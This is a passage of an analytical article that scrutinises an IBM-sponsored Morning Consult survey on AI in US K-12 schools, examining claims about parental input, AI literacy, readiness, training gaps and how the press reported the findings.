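In every column, the most common answer is that school systems should be mainly responsible for the rules, though it never reaches a majority. Only 27% of parents want parents to have that role, so most of the 77% who want a say evidently don't want the main responsibility.

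Few parents chose government, yet the Century Foundation reported that 77% of voters want government rules on technology in schools. *Voters express broad concerns about AI and tech in schools, survey shows* (Finkel, 2026) covered that poll on the same day that IBM published its own. Given three options, 49% of voters wanted classroom technology and AI kept to a minimum under government limits, 28% wanted schools to embrace proven tools under government rules, and 23% wanted schools to be free to decide without new rules.

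Someone who wanted the local school district to set strict limits had no suitable answer among the three, and would probably have chosen the first. In IBM's survey, the same person could have chosen school systems. The two results are compatible if many people want firm rules and care less about who writes them. They do not show that 77% of parents want the federal government to regulate AI in classrooms, especially as only 14% said federal oversight would increase their confidence.

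Respondents who had named school systems then chose who within those systems should take the lead. For preparing students, parents and educators both most often chose classroom teachers (30% of parents and 29% of educators), followed by curriculum or instructional specialists (26% and 25%).

Morning Consult claims in a slide heading that both educators and parents want district leaders to take the lead in setting the rules. Educators did choose district leaders most often, at 27%, with classroom teachers next at 21%. But 24% of parents chose curriculum specialists and 23% chose district leaders, which is effectively a tie. The margin of error for that difference is about ±6.5 points with the stated base of 432 parents, and wider if the true base is nearer 350. Even the 6-point lead for district leaders among educators is within its margin of about ±6.3 points.

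The heading also leaves out everyone who had not named school systems. Since 42% of educators named school systems for setting the rules and 27% of those chose district leaders, only about 11% of all educators gave the answer that the heading attributes to the whole group. Among parents, the figure was about 8%.

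## What should students learn about AI, when, and how ready are they?

Morning Consult asked educators and parents to choose one of four views on AI's place in K-12 education.

| View | All educators | Parents | Middle school educators | High school educators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy should be a required part of the curriculum | 23% | 17% | 27% | 34% |
| AI literacy should be an elective or optional subject | 36% | 23% | 44% | 37% |
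| AI can be a useful classroom tool but doesn't need its own class | 29% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| AI does not belong in K-12 education at this time | 12% | 28% | 7% | 6% |

IBM combined the first two answers and reported that 59% of educators and 40% of parents want AI literacy to be a subject, required or elective. Fewer than a quarter of either group would require it. With the third answer included, 88% of educators and 72% of parents accept AI in schools in some form. An opponent of AI in schools could just as accurately report that 60% of parents chose an answer without an AI class.

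Educators and parents differ mainly over an elective, apart from the gap on whether AI belongs in schools at all. Educators were 13 points more likely to favour an elective. The 3-point difference on AI as a classroom tool could be due to chance. Morning Consult wrote in its summary that 59% of educators and 40% of parents think AI literacy should be an elective, but the figures for an elective alone are 36% and 23%.

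Elementary educators seem to think more like parents. Roughly 44% of them want AI literacy as a subject, assuming they carry about the same weight here as in the earlier estimates. Among middle and high school educators the figure is 71%, compared with 43% of parents with children at those levels. Educators and parents therefore appear to disagree most about older students.

The four answers also combine two issues, whether students should learn about AI and whether classes should use it. A parent who wants lessons on how chatbots work, but no chatbots in the classroom, would probably choose one of the first two answers and be counted among the 72% who accept AI.

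Parents who chose the last answer may not have been thinking of AI lessons. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who joined a campaign for a moratorium in New York. Her son, then in fourth grade, had told her that his class was phasing out physical books in favour of reading assessments that used AI. A parent with that experience could easily say that AI doesn't belong in schools and still want a teenager to learn why chatbots make mistakes.

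### A separate course or part of every subject

Michael Rubin, the Massachusetts principal who was surprised by educators' confidence, opposes adding a course on AI literacy. He told Vilcarino that schools should embed it in all subjects, as they do with digital literacy. He argued that a separate course would make AI the job of one person or another instead of a "community responsibility." A history teacher might then leave it to a colleague to explain that chatbots invent sources, even though students are most likely to encounter an invented source in history class.

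Rodgers heads the organisation running the next round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. According to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*, Rodgers wants schools to teach AI skills as part of broader digital literacy. They could still do this in a separate class, as long as it covered more than AI.

The main argument for a separate course is practical. Teaching AI in every subject requires every teacher to know something about it, and few educators have had extensive training. A course needs only one or two well-trained teachers in each school. It is also on the timetable, so a principal can check that the lessons happened. An elective has the same advantages but misses the students who don't choose it, and they may be the ones who know least.

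Rubin's position doesn't fit any of the four survey answers well. Someone who agreed with him could have chosen either "a required part of the curriculum", because every student would learn about AI, or "doesn't need its own class". So the 59% and 40% don't show how many people want a separate course.

Schools may already teach more about AI than students notice. In a nationally representative survey of nearly 500 teachers, principals and district leaders in December and January, 80% said high school students in their districts were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, Vilcarino reported. Education Week (2026) noted that in other surveys, many teenagers said they weren't getting this instruction, and that the AI topic they most often discussed with teachers was when they may use it for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off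 Critical Thinking* (2026), which presents one of those surveys, concluded that training in AI literacy lags behind use.

Both accounts could be true. The educators answered about their whole district, so some might have said yes because of a single elective in one high school. They may also count a talk about the rules as a lesson. Even the rules seem inconsistent across schools, since K-12 Dive reported that only about one in three middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework.

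### Careers and college degrees

Most educators (74%) and parents (65%) agreed that learning about AI will help prepare students for future careers. Agreement was higher among high school educators (83%) than middle school educators (72%), perhaps because high school students are closer to starting work. But only 40% of parents want AI literacy as a subject, so at least a quarter of parents expect the career benefit without wanting a class.

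The groups also disagreed about college. When Morning Consult asked whether the growth of AI had changed how they saw the value of a four-year degree, 41% of educators said a degree now felt more essential and 25% said less. Among parents, 24% said more and 30% said less. IBM reported those two figures for parents but left out their most common answer, that AI had not changed their view (31%). Another 16% of parents were unsure.

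### When students should start

Middle school was the choice of 41% of educators and 41% of parents when asked when children should start to learn about AI. Most people in both groups chose a different stage, and the question excluded everyone who had said that AI does not belong in K-12 education. Based on the matching percentages, IBM reported that educators and parents agree on when to start. Morning Consult went further in a slide heading and called middle school "the agreed starting point".

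The first two columns below show the published answers, from 919 educators and 765 parents. The last two are estimates for everyone in the survey, calculated by multiplying each published figure by the share of that group who accept AI in schools (88% of educators and 72% of parents). For middle school, that gives 0.41 × 88% = 36% of educators and 0.41 × 72% = 30% of parents.

| When students should first learn about AI | Educators asked | Parents asked | All educators (estimated) | All parents (estimated) |
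|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before kindergarten | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Elementary school | 21% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| Middle school | 41% | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| High school | 29% | 25% | 26% | 18% |
| College | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| AI does not belong in K-12 education at this time | – | – | 12% | 28% |

Among all parents, about as many reject AI in schools for now as want lessons to start in middle school. Some of the 28% might have named a starting age for later years if Morning Consult had asked them. The question included the words "if at all", but the published chart shows no "never" answer.

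Middle school is still the most defensible single choice for when students should start learning about AI, because it was the most popular stage among both educators and parents and falls in the middle of the range. Of those who answered the question, 66% of educators and 70% of parents wanted students to start by the end of grade 8. Of everyone surveyed, the shares were about 58% of educators and 50% of parents.

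Morning Consult did not say what learning about AI would involve, so it is less clear what would start at that age. Ying Xu, who researches AI and children's learning at Harvard University, says in UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age* that parents can begin talking about AI when children are quite young, because many already encounter it at home or hear about it from friends. Her advice is about talking about AI, which doesn't require a child to use it.

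Many children also start using AI before middle school. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* cites a 2026 study in which 9.4% of American children aged 8 and 9, and 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12, used generative AI apps on their devices. Most major platforms don't allow users under 13. If a school waited until grade 6 to start teaching about AI, several children in the class would probably have used a chatbot already.

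New York City's moratorium covers all of middle school, but a teacher there could still explain how AI works or show printed examples of its mistakes. The policy therefore conflicts with the survey's most popular answer only if students have to use AI to learn about it.

Researchers haven't settled what students should learn about AI at each age. *Preparing K–12 Students With AI Literacy* (Chakraburty, Ober and Liu, 2025) proposes an order in which students might build up their knowledge of AI, but describes it as hypothesised.

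### How ready adults think students are

Morning Consult asked respondents how ready "today's K-12 students" are to do six things, on a scale from 1 (not at all ready) to 5 (very ready). The table shows the share who answered 4 or 5.

| Students are ready to | All educators | Parents | Middle school educators | High school educators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what AI is and how it works | 50% | 30% | 63% | 53% |
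| Recognise content generated by AI | 44% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Use AI tools responsibly | 43% | 27% | 58% | 56% |
| Be prepared for jobs in an AI-driven economy | 42% | 28% | 56% | 56% |
| Know when it is and isn't appropriate to use AI | 42% | 27% | 58% | 57% |
| Think critically before accepting AI outputs | 42% | 26% | 56% | 59% |

These are adults' opinions of students in general. The 50% in the first row means that half of educators gave students a high rating, not that half of students understand AI. Morning Consult didn't publish results for the rest of the scale, so it is unclear how many people chose the middle point and how many thought students were unready.

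One of the company's key findings wrongly gives the share of parents who are confident that their children know what AI is as 20%. The survey figure is 30%, and 20 is the number of percentage points by which parents trail educators.

IBM wrote that educators see AI readiness "increasing in later grades". It cited the ratings for jobs and critical thinking, which were 42% among all educators and between 56% and 59% among those in middle and high schools. Middle school educators rated students higher than high school educators did on the other four of the six skills, but not on these two.

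Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is understanding AI, which drops from 63% to 53%, more than the ±7.9-point margin of error. The clearest change between middle and high school therefore goes against IBM's statement.

Ratings seem to rise after elementary school. If the earlier estimate of elementary educators' weight is right, about 39% of them gave students a high rating for understanding AI, and between 22% and 29% did so for each of the other five skills. Except for understanding AI, these figures are close to those from parents. High ratings from middle and high school staff may explain some of the gap between educators and parents.

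Everyone rated K-12 students as a whole, so even this pattern doesn't show that educators believe students improve with age. Educators probably had their own students in mind, but a high school teacher who followed the wording would have included six-year-olds. Asking each educator to rate students in a particular grade would test IBM's statement more fairly.

The ratings also vary little from one skill to the next, ranging from 26% to 31% among parents and from 53% to 59% among high school educators. Students probably aren't equally good at skills as different as spotting a fake image, preparing for a job and doubting a chatbot's answer. Respondents may have based all their ratings on a general impression of young people and AI.

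### Tests of students' AI literacy

No national results appear to exist yet from tests of American students' AI literacy. The first may come from PISA, which is run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and will include Media and AI Literacy as a special subject in 2029. Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* explains that the test will assess whether students can engage "proactively, critically and responsibly" with media platforms and AI. Results are unlikely before 2030. The IEA, the association that runs another international study, of students' computer skills, plans to add a focus on AI to it in 2028 (IEA, 2025).

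Smaller tests already exist, such as the AI Literacy Concept Inventory, which Zhang and colleagues mention. Its developers checked it on 981 middle school students, and researchers have used it to measure what students learned from an AI course. A school district could give its own students a test like this without waiting for PISA.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* observed 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French school as they worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the students weren't told that half of the prompts left out important information, which made the chatbot likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

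| What students did | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* found that students without the workshop accepted poor prompts nearly as often as good ones, and usually asked nothing further when the chatbot's answer was weak. Students who took the workshop judged the answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. The result supports setting aside time for AI literacy, though the study did not compare a dedicated lesson with teaching spread across subjects.

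The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. Most students used GPT-4o mini, an older model, and newer chatbots may give better answers to poor prompts. How long the benefit lasted is unknown.

In the survey, 56% of middle school educators gave students a high rating for thinking critically about AI's output. The French study covered only one school, so it can't show whether American educators are right about their students, but it does show how a researcher could check. In an earlier study that used the same kind of problems, students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones, so a student who seems at ease with a chatbot may not be using it well.

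Students also need ordinary reading skills to judge a chatbot's answer. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reported steep falls in reading scores since 2022, including in evaluating information and thinking critically about a text. The share of cases in which students read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. These findings don't prove that chatbots caused the decline, but they suggest that an AI course alone won't give students all the skills on the survey's list.

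### Whether AI helps students learn

A student can be good at using AI and still learn less because of it. In March, K-12 Dive reported that only 20 of over 1,100 papers on AI in K-12 education had evaluated its impact on students or teachers, according to the SCALE Initiative, a research programme at Stanford University.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the original review from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, gives a different total. It drew its 20 studies from a collection that held just over 800 papers in October 2025 and may have passed 1,100 by the time the review came out. The 20 were the studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, and other papers had examined AI's impact with weaker methods.

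In a November update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 strong studies in a collection of 1,686 papers. Of the 868 papers added since the first review, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies, and 32 of those counted as strong. Five of the new studies tested AI tools with students in American K-12 schools, compared with none in March. Most of the research on students still involves college students.

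Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce their work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. One study they reviewed, by Rismanchian and colleagues, used data from an online maths platform in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on written practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, they then did worse on written problems relative to graph problems.

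Tools designed for teaching have had mixed results. Heldreth and colleagues gave 58 American high school students either an ordinary digital textbook or an AI version with quizzes and feedback. Those with the AI version scored higher, both immediately and three to seven days later. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths programme for middle school students. The tutor significantly improved scores on the practised material only when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. It produced no significant overall gain on a later test.

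Teachers' own use of AI can affect students too. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave secondary school teachers a general AI tool. The teachers used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they seldom revised much. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the tool. Test scores did not change overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. Creating classroom materials was also the most common teaching use in IBM's survey. American teachers may edit what they generate more carefully. An earlier study in England also found that AI saved teachers preparation time with no detectable loss of quality in their lesson plans.

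Other summaries of the research are much more positive, but some of them are unreliable. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Barshay (2026) reported in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week of AI-supported teaching with students who had no study sessions at all. The extra teaching alone could explain the better results.

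Early in 2026, the economist David Deming thought that the few good studies clearly showed harm when students used AI without guidelines or guardrails. After reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, he wrote in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) that they had given him "some cause for optimism". His new view is compatible with the Stanford review, since both distinguish between good and bad ways of using AI.

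In November, the Harvard Graduate School of Education launched the Compass Collaborative to advise schools and families before the evidence on AI is complete. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate School of Education Launches Initiative To Guide AI Use* (2026) quotes the school's dean, Nonie Lesaux, as saying that people have to make decisions about AI faster than evidence accumulates. The project's main resource covers ten areas of development, such as numeracy and creativity, in eight age ranges from birth to 40. For each area and age range, it describes how AI might help or hinder development.

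According to Compass Collaborative's *AI Guidance by Age*, its library of more than 5,000 papers combines early research on AI in education with research on how people learn and develop, and every entry is based on the latter. Education Week's headline, *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026), could therefore give the mistaken impression that all 5,000 studies were about AI. AI summarised the papers, and human researchers wrote and checked the advice.

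Compass Collaborative calls each entry "a hypothesis, not a firm finding" and expects that settled evidence may take a decade or more. A district deciding whether to start AI lessons in grade 4 or grade 7 could compare the entries for ages 9 to 11 and 12 to 14, but these are informed guesses that researchers have not yet tested in classrooms.

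## Does the survey show that AI adoption is outpacing readiness?

IBM based its headline claim that AI adoption is running ahead of readiness on routine classroom use of AI and educators' limited preparation for it. The conclusion is IBM's own. Morning Consult's key findings cover the disagreement between educators and parents, the age at which students should start learning about AI, and parents' wish for a say. None of them compares the growth of AI use with that of anything else. Morning Consult wrote above its chart on training that "AI training is widespread, but often limited", while IBM summed up the training results as "Educator preparation is not keeping pace".

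The claim that AI is routine holds fairly well for middle and high schools, where about three-quarters of teachers reported using it weekly, but less well for elementary schools, where 45% did. IBM compared weekly use in middle and high schools with training across all grades, which makes the gap look wider. Middle school use (76%) exceeds all-grade training (20%) by 56 points. When both figures cover the same grades, the gap is 50 points in middle schools (76% use and 26% training), 44 points in high schools (73% and 29%), and 38 points across all grades (58% and 20%).

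### How the cut-offs change the comparison

IBM also applied a looser standard to use than to training. It included teachers in the use figure if they chose either of the two answers indicating the most frequent use, but it counted educators as trained only if they chose the top answer about training.

| Measure | Who answered | Top answer | Top two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in the classroom | 626 classroom teachers | 22% (daily or almost daily) | 58% (at least a few times a week) |
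| Training | 1,019 educators | 20% (extensive) | 61% (any formal training) |
| Feeling prepared | 1,019 educators | 31% (very) | 83% (at least somewhat) |
| Feeling confident | 1,019 educators | 27% (very) | 78% (at least somewhat) |

If we count only the top answer to each question, daily use and extensive training are about equally common, and a larger share of educators feel very prepared. If we count the top two answers, all three measures of readiness are higher than weekly use. The large gap IBM reports appears only when the cut-off for training is stricter than the one for use.

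The same comparison can be made within each grade level. The elementary figures are estimates, worked out with the same approximate weights as before.

| Level | Daily use | Extensive training | Weekly use | Any formal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary (estimated, except weekly use) | 9% | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| Middle school | 36% | 26% | 76% | 73% |
| High school | 45% | 29% | 73% | 76% |

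Daily use exceeds extensive training by 10 percentage points in middle schools and 16 in high schools, and both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce. IBM's case that adoption is outpacing readiness is therefore stronger in the higher grades than in the national figures. But weekly use and formal training are within 3 points of each other at every level.

The use figures also cover only classroom teachers, while the training figures include principals, district leaders and other staff. In autumn 2025, Education Week's research centre found that school and district leaders were more likely than teachers to have attended at least one session on AI (Langreo, 2025, *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*). If the same is true in IBM's survey, the 61% figure is somewhat higher than the share of classroom teachers who have had training.

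The two scales have no common unit, so matching the cut-offs doesn't make the comparison fair. Nobody has established how many workshops a teacher needs before a class can sensibly use AI every day. IBM could reasonably argue that using AI a few times a week is enough to affect how children learn, while one webinar is not enough to prepare their teacher. That would justify the different cut-offs, but IBM didn't make the argument.

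A better test would be to count the teachers whose classes use AI often and who have had little training themselves. The published figures set limits on that number. If classroom teachers have had as much training as other educators at their level, 74% of middle school teachers lack extensive training and 76% have weekly AI use. The two groups must overlap by at least:

76 + 74 − 100 = 50%

So at least half of middle school teachers would have AI in their classroom every week without having had extensive training, as would at least 44% of high school teachers and 38% of teachers across all grades. This is the strongest support for IBM's claim in the data, and it is stronger if teachers have had less training than their leaders.

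The result is very different for teachers with no formal training. By the same method, between 3% and 27% of middle school teachers use AI weekly and have no formal training. In high schools the range is zero to 24%. These ranges are too wide to show whether nearly all frequent users have had training or about a quarter of teachers use AI often without it. Morning Consult could settle this by comparing each teacher's answers about AI use and training.

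### How people rate the school system

Morning Consult asked educators and parents to rate the US education system's ability to adapt to AI, which was the closest the survey came to testing IBM's headline. Two of the four answer choices described schools as falling behind or failing to keep up.

| Answer | Educators | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong ("schools are adapting well") | 24% | 16% |
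| Somewhat strong ("some progress, but gaps remain") | 52% | 41% |
| Somewhat weak ("schools are falling behind") | 20% | 33% |
| Very weak ("schools are not keeping up at all") | about 4% | 9% |

IBM reported only the first row. If it had added the top two answers together, as it did for classroom use, it would have reported 76% of educators and 57% of parents. Only about 24% of educators and 42% of parents chose an answer that matches the headline.

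However, the second answer is hard to classify because it combines the word "strong" with an acknowledgment that gaps remain. If it is grouped with the two lower answers instead, 76% of educators and 83% of parents see gaps or worse. An answer that mentions both progress and gaps will appeal to almost anyone without a firm opinion, so the 52% of educators who chose it are weak evidence for either side.

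IBM handled this question more carefully than Morning Consult. IBM wrote in its release that schools are making progress but few people think they are adapting "especially well". Morning Consult wrote that "only 16%" of parents say schools are adapting well, which could suggest that the other 84% think schools are adapting badly.

Educators who use AI were more likely to rate the system as strong, though Morning Consult gave no figures. They may have seen schools coping, or they may simply like the technology. Few respondents can know much about the national system, so most were probably judging it from one or two schools and the news.

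### Whether use has grown faster than preparation

The survey does not show that AI adoption is outpacing readiness, because Morning Consult published results from July 2026 only. Showing that would require measuring both use and readiness at least twice. Even a large gap between use and training might have been shrinking at the time.

Education Week's research centre has asked teachers about both AI adoption and readiness since 2023. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*, reported that the share of teachers who used AI "a little", "some" or "a lot" was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The 2023 figure comes from December and the 2025 figure from July, according to Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*.

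Fewer teachers rejected AI outright over the same period. Meyer noted in *Education Week: Teacher AI Use Hasn't Budged in a Year* that 37% of teachers surveyed in December 2023 had never used AI tools and didn't plan to start. By 2025, that share had fallen to 21%. Educators' use of AI then stopped growing, and Langreo reported in late November 2026 that it had held steady over the past year.

In 2023, 13% of teachers had received at least a little AI training. *Teachers Desperately Need AI Training. How Many Are Getting It?* (Langreo, 2024) describes a survey that included 553 teachers, in which more than seven in ten still had none early in 2024. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) puts the share without training at almost 60% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% last winter. The table shows the share who had received some training.

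| Year | Teachers using AI | Teachers with any AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34% | 13% |
| 2024 | 32% | 29% early in the year, 42% in October |
| 2025 | 61% | 50% in autumn |
| 2026 | Steady | 58% in winter |

IBM's headline claim that AI adoption is outpacing readiness describes the period between 2024 and 2025 well, but it was more accurate a year ago than it is now. Use rose by 29 points, while training rose by 8 points between the October 2024 survey and the following autumn. Training has since been catching up. The share of teachers with any training rose by another 8 points in a few months, and the share with several sessions or ongoing training rose from 19% to 31%, while use barely changed.

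Over the whole period, training grew by 45 points and use by 27. In autumn 2024, more teachers had attended a session on AI than were using it. Whether use is outpacing preparation therefore depends heavily on the starting date.

The series has several weaknesses:

- The wording changed. The 2023 figure counts "at least a little" training on AI in teachers' work, the 2025 figure counts sessions, and the latest one is about using generative AI in the classroom.
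- Each survey questioned a new sample of a few hundred teachers. A change of 8 points is only a little more than chance would normally produce between samples of that size.
- The published figures differ slightly. Langreo (2024), in *‘We’re at a Disadvantage,’ and Other Teacher Sentiments on AI*, gave 43% for October 2024, and a later article gave 42%.
- Training accumulates. A teacher who attended one webinar in 2023 still counts as trained in 2026, however much the tools have changed, but a teacher who stops using AI may drop out of the use figure.

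The figures for AI use also combine very different habits. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, a non-profit that trains teachers, asked what "a little" or "a lot" of use looks like in practice. A teacher who used AI once a month in 2025 and every day in 2026 would count the same in both years. Students' use could also have grown without affecting the figure, and RAND's surveys suggest that it did. College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, found that 84% of high school students were using generative AI for schoolwork by the end of a school year, 5 points more than a few months earlier. If "adoption" means student use, IBM may be right that it is still moving faster than schools are.

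HMH's *The 2026 Educator Confidence Report (ECR) Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* (2026) makes nearly the same claim as IBM, that "adoption is outrunning readiness," but with results from two years. HMH, a publisher of school materials, surveyed 1,200 educators and found that the share using AI tools in their work had risen from 67% to 80%, while its index of how educators rate their own knowledge, skills and comfort with AI stayed at 66.0.

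By another of HMH's measures, however, readiness kept pace with use. The share of educators who felt confident that they knew what to teach students about AI rose by 13 points, to 62%, and use rose by the same amount. The growth in use also conflicts with the plateau that Education Week reported and with Gallup's figure of 59% for the last school year. HMH also has a commercial interest, since it publishes curriculum materials and its article recommends AI built into the curriculum.

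### IBM's interest in the result

IBM announced a problem and its own remedy, the fellowship, in the same release. A sponsor can influence what the public hears by choosing the questions, the cut-offs and the headline, without tampering with anyone's answers. The release included the 20% with extensive training but left out the 61% with some formal training, the 78% who felt at least somewhat confident and the 83% who felt at least somewhat prepared. All of the omitted figures would have made the need for a training programme look smaller.

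IBM published Morning Consult's full set of charts, so readers can find the missing figures there. The selection may simply reflect press offices' habit of looking for a gap or a surprise.

Organisations with no fellowship to promote have found similar gaps, which is the best reply to suspicion of IBM. The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024-25, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school, GovTech reported. This is a fairer comparison than IBM's because it covers any use and any training, and the gap is still about 35 points. In Education Week's figures for 2025, the gap is 11 points (61% for use and 50% for training).

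Guidance seems to be further behind than training. Gallup found that 82% of teachers had no formal guidance on using AI in their work. *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that half of schools have no AI policy, while four in five American students use AI for schoolwork. According to College Board, one in five high schools allow AI without a formal policy.

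Some schools are deliberately waiting to write AI policies. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that his school would rather wait for the state board than write a policy and have to redo it. By May 2026, at least seven states required districts to have AI policies, and 36 education departments, including Puerto Rico's, had issued guidance, but Illinois was not among them.

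Independent sources also support IBM's decision to count only extensive training, because a single session may achieve very little. *Six Big Questions About AI and K-12 Education* (2025) reported that only about one-fifth of the 1,135 educators surveyed in autumn 2024 had received good or excellent training in using AI for teaching. Since 43% of the teachers surveyed had attended at least one session, roughly half of those with training don't seem to have considered it good. A year later, about a third of teachers had attended only one session, which Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science teaching, said "could've been really basic".

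The content of the training also matters. Anthony Salutari, a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that his team had introduced teachers to AI for planning lessons and writing emails, but that moving on to using it in teaching and learning was harder. HMH similarly found that 87% of educators were confident that their own use of AI was effective for teaching, but only 62% were confident about what to teach students.

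Offering more courses may not solve this. In a survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% said they were not at all eager to learn about integrating AI into their teaching, and 24% were slightly eager. Some of the teachers without training may not want it, or may doubt that AI belongs in their classroom.

IBM is one of several technology companies training teachers. A photo caption in Vilcarino's article describes the National Academy for AI Instruction, a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers and major AI developers that aims to train 400,000 teachers. The rise in training since 2023 may therefore be partly due to companies that benefit when schools use AI. That doesn't make the training bad, but a count of sessions doesn't show whether teachers learned to judge AI's output or just saw a demonstration of one company's product.

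These other surveys make it more credible that many teachers use AI without much preparation or guidance. They give less support to the claim that adoption is "outpacing" readiness, because most of them, like IBM's, cover a single date.

### How the press reported the headline

PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' announcements, carried the release under IBM's headline unchanged. Other outlets altered it.

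Technical Education Post's *IBM Study Finds Schools Are Adopting AI Faster Than They Can Govern* changed the original claim about readiness to one about governance, which the survey supports less well. Morning Consult asked educators whether unclear or absent policies were among their biggest barriers, and 30% said yes, but it never asked whether their school had a policy or enforced one. The article also presented teachers' reports of weekly use as use in "76% of middle school classrooms". It said the results were weighted to reflect the target populations, which Morning Consult's slides don't state.

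Yet the same article pointed out that IBM had sponsored the study and was launching a programme alongside it, and told readers to treat the results as "survey evidence rather than an independent national audit". It also advised schools to separate education about AI from adopting AI products.

Education Week took nearly the opposite message from the survey. Vilcarino's article was headlined "Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?" and opened with the 83% instead of the 20%. Both figures are real, but IBM reported only the top answer on training, while Education Week combined the top two on preparedness. In the article, IBM's Nixon-Saintil still argued that educators need training and support.

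By November, Education Week was closer to IBM's view. It published *Fast-Moving AI Leaves Teacher Training Struggling to Keep Up* (2026) and *Teachers Pinpoint What’s Missing in Professional Development About AI* (2026) on the same day. Nine days later, it reported that teachers' use of AI had stopped growing.
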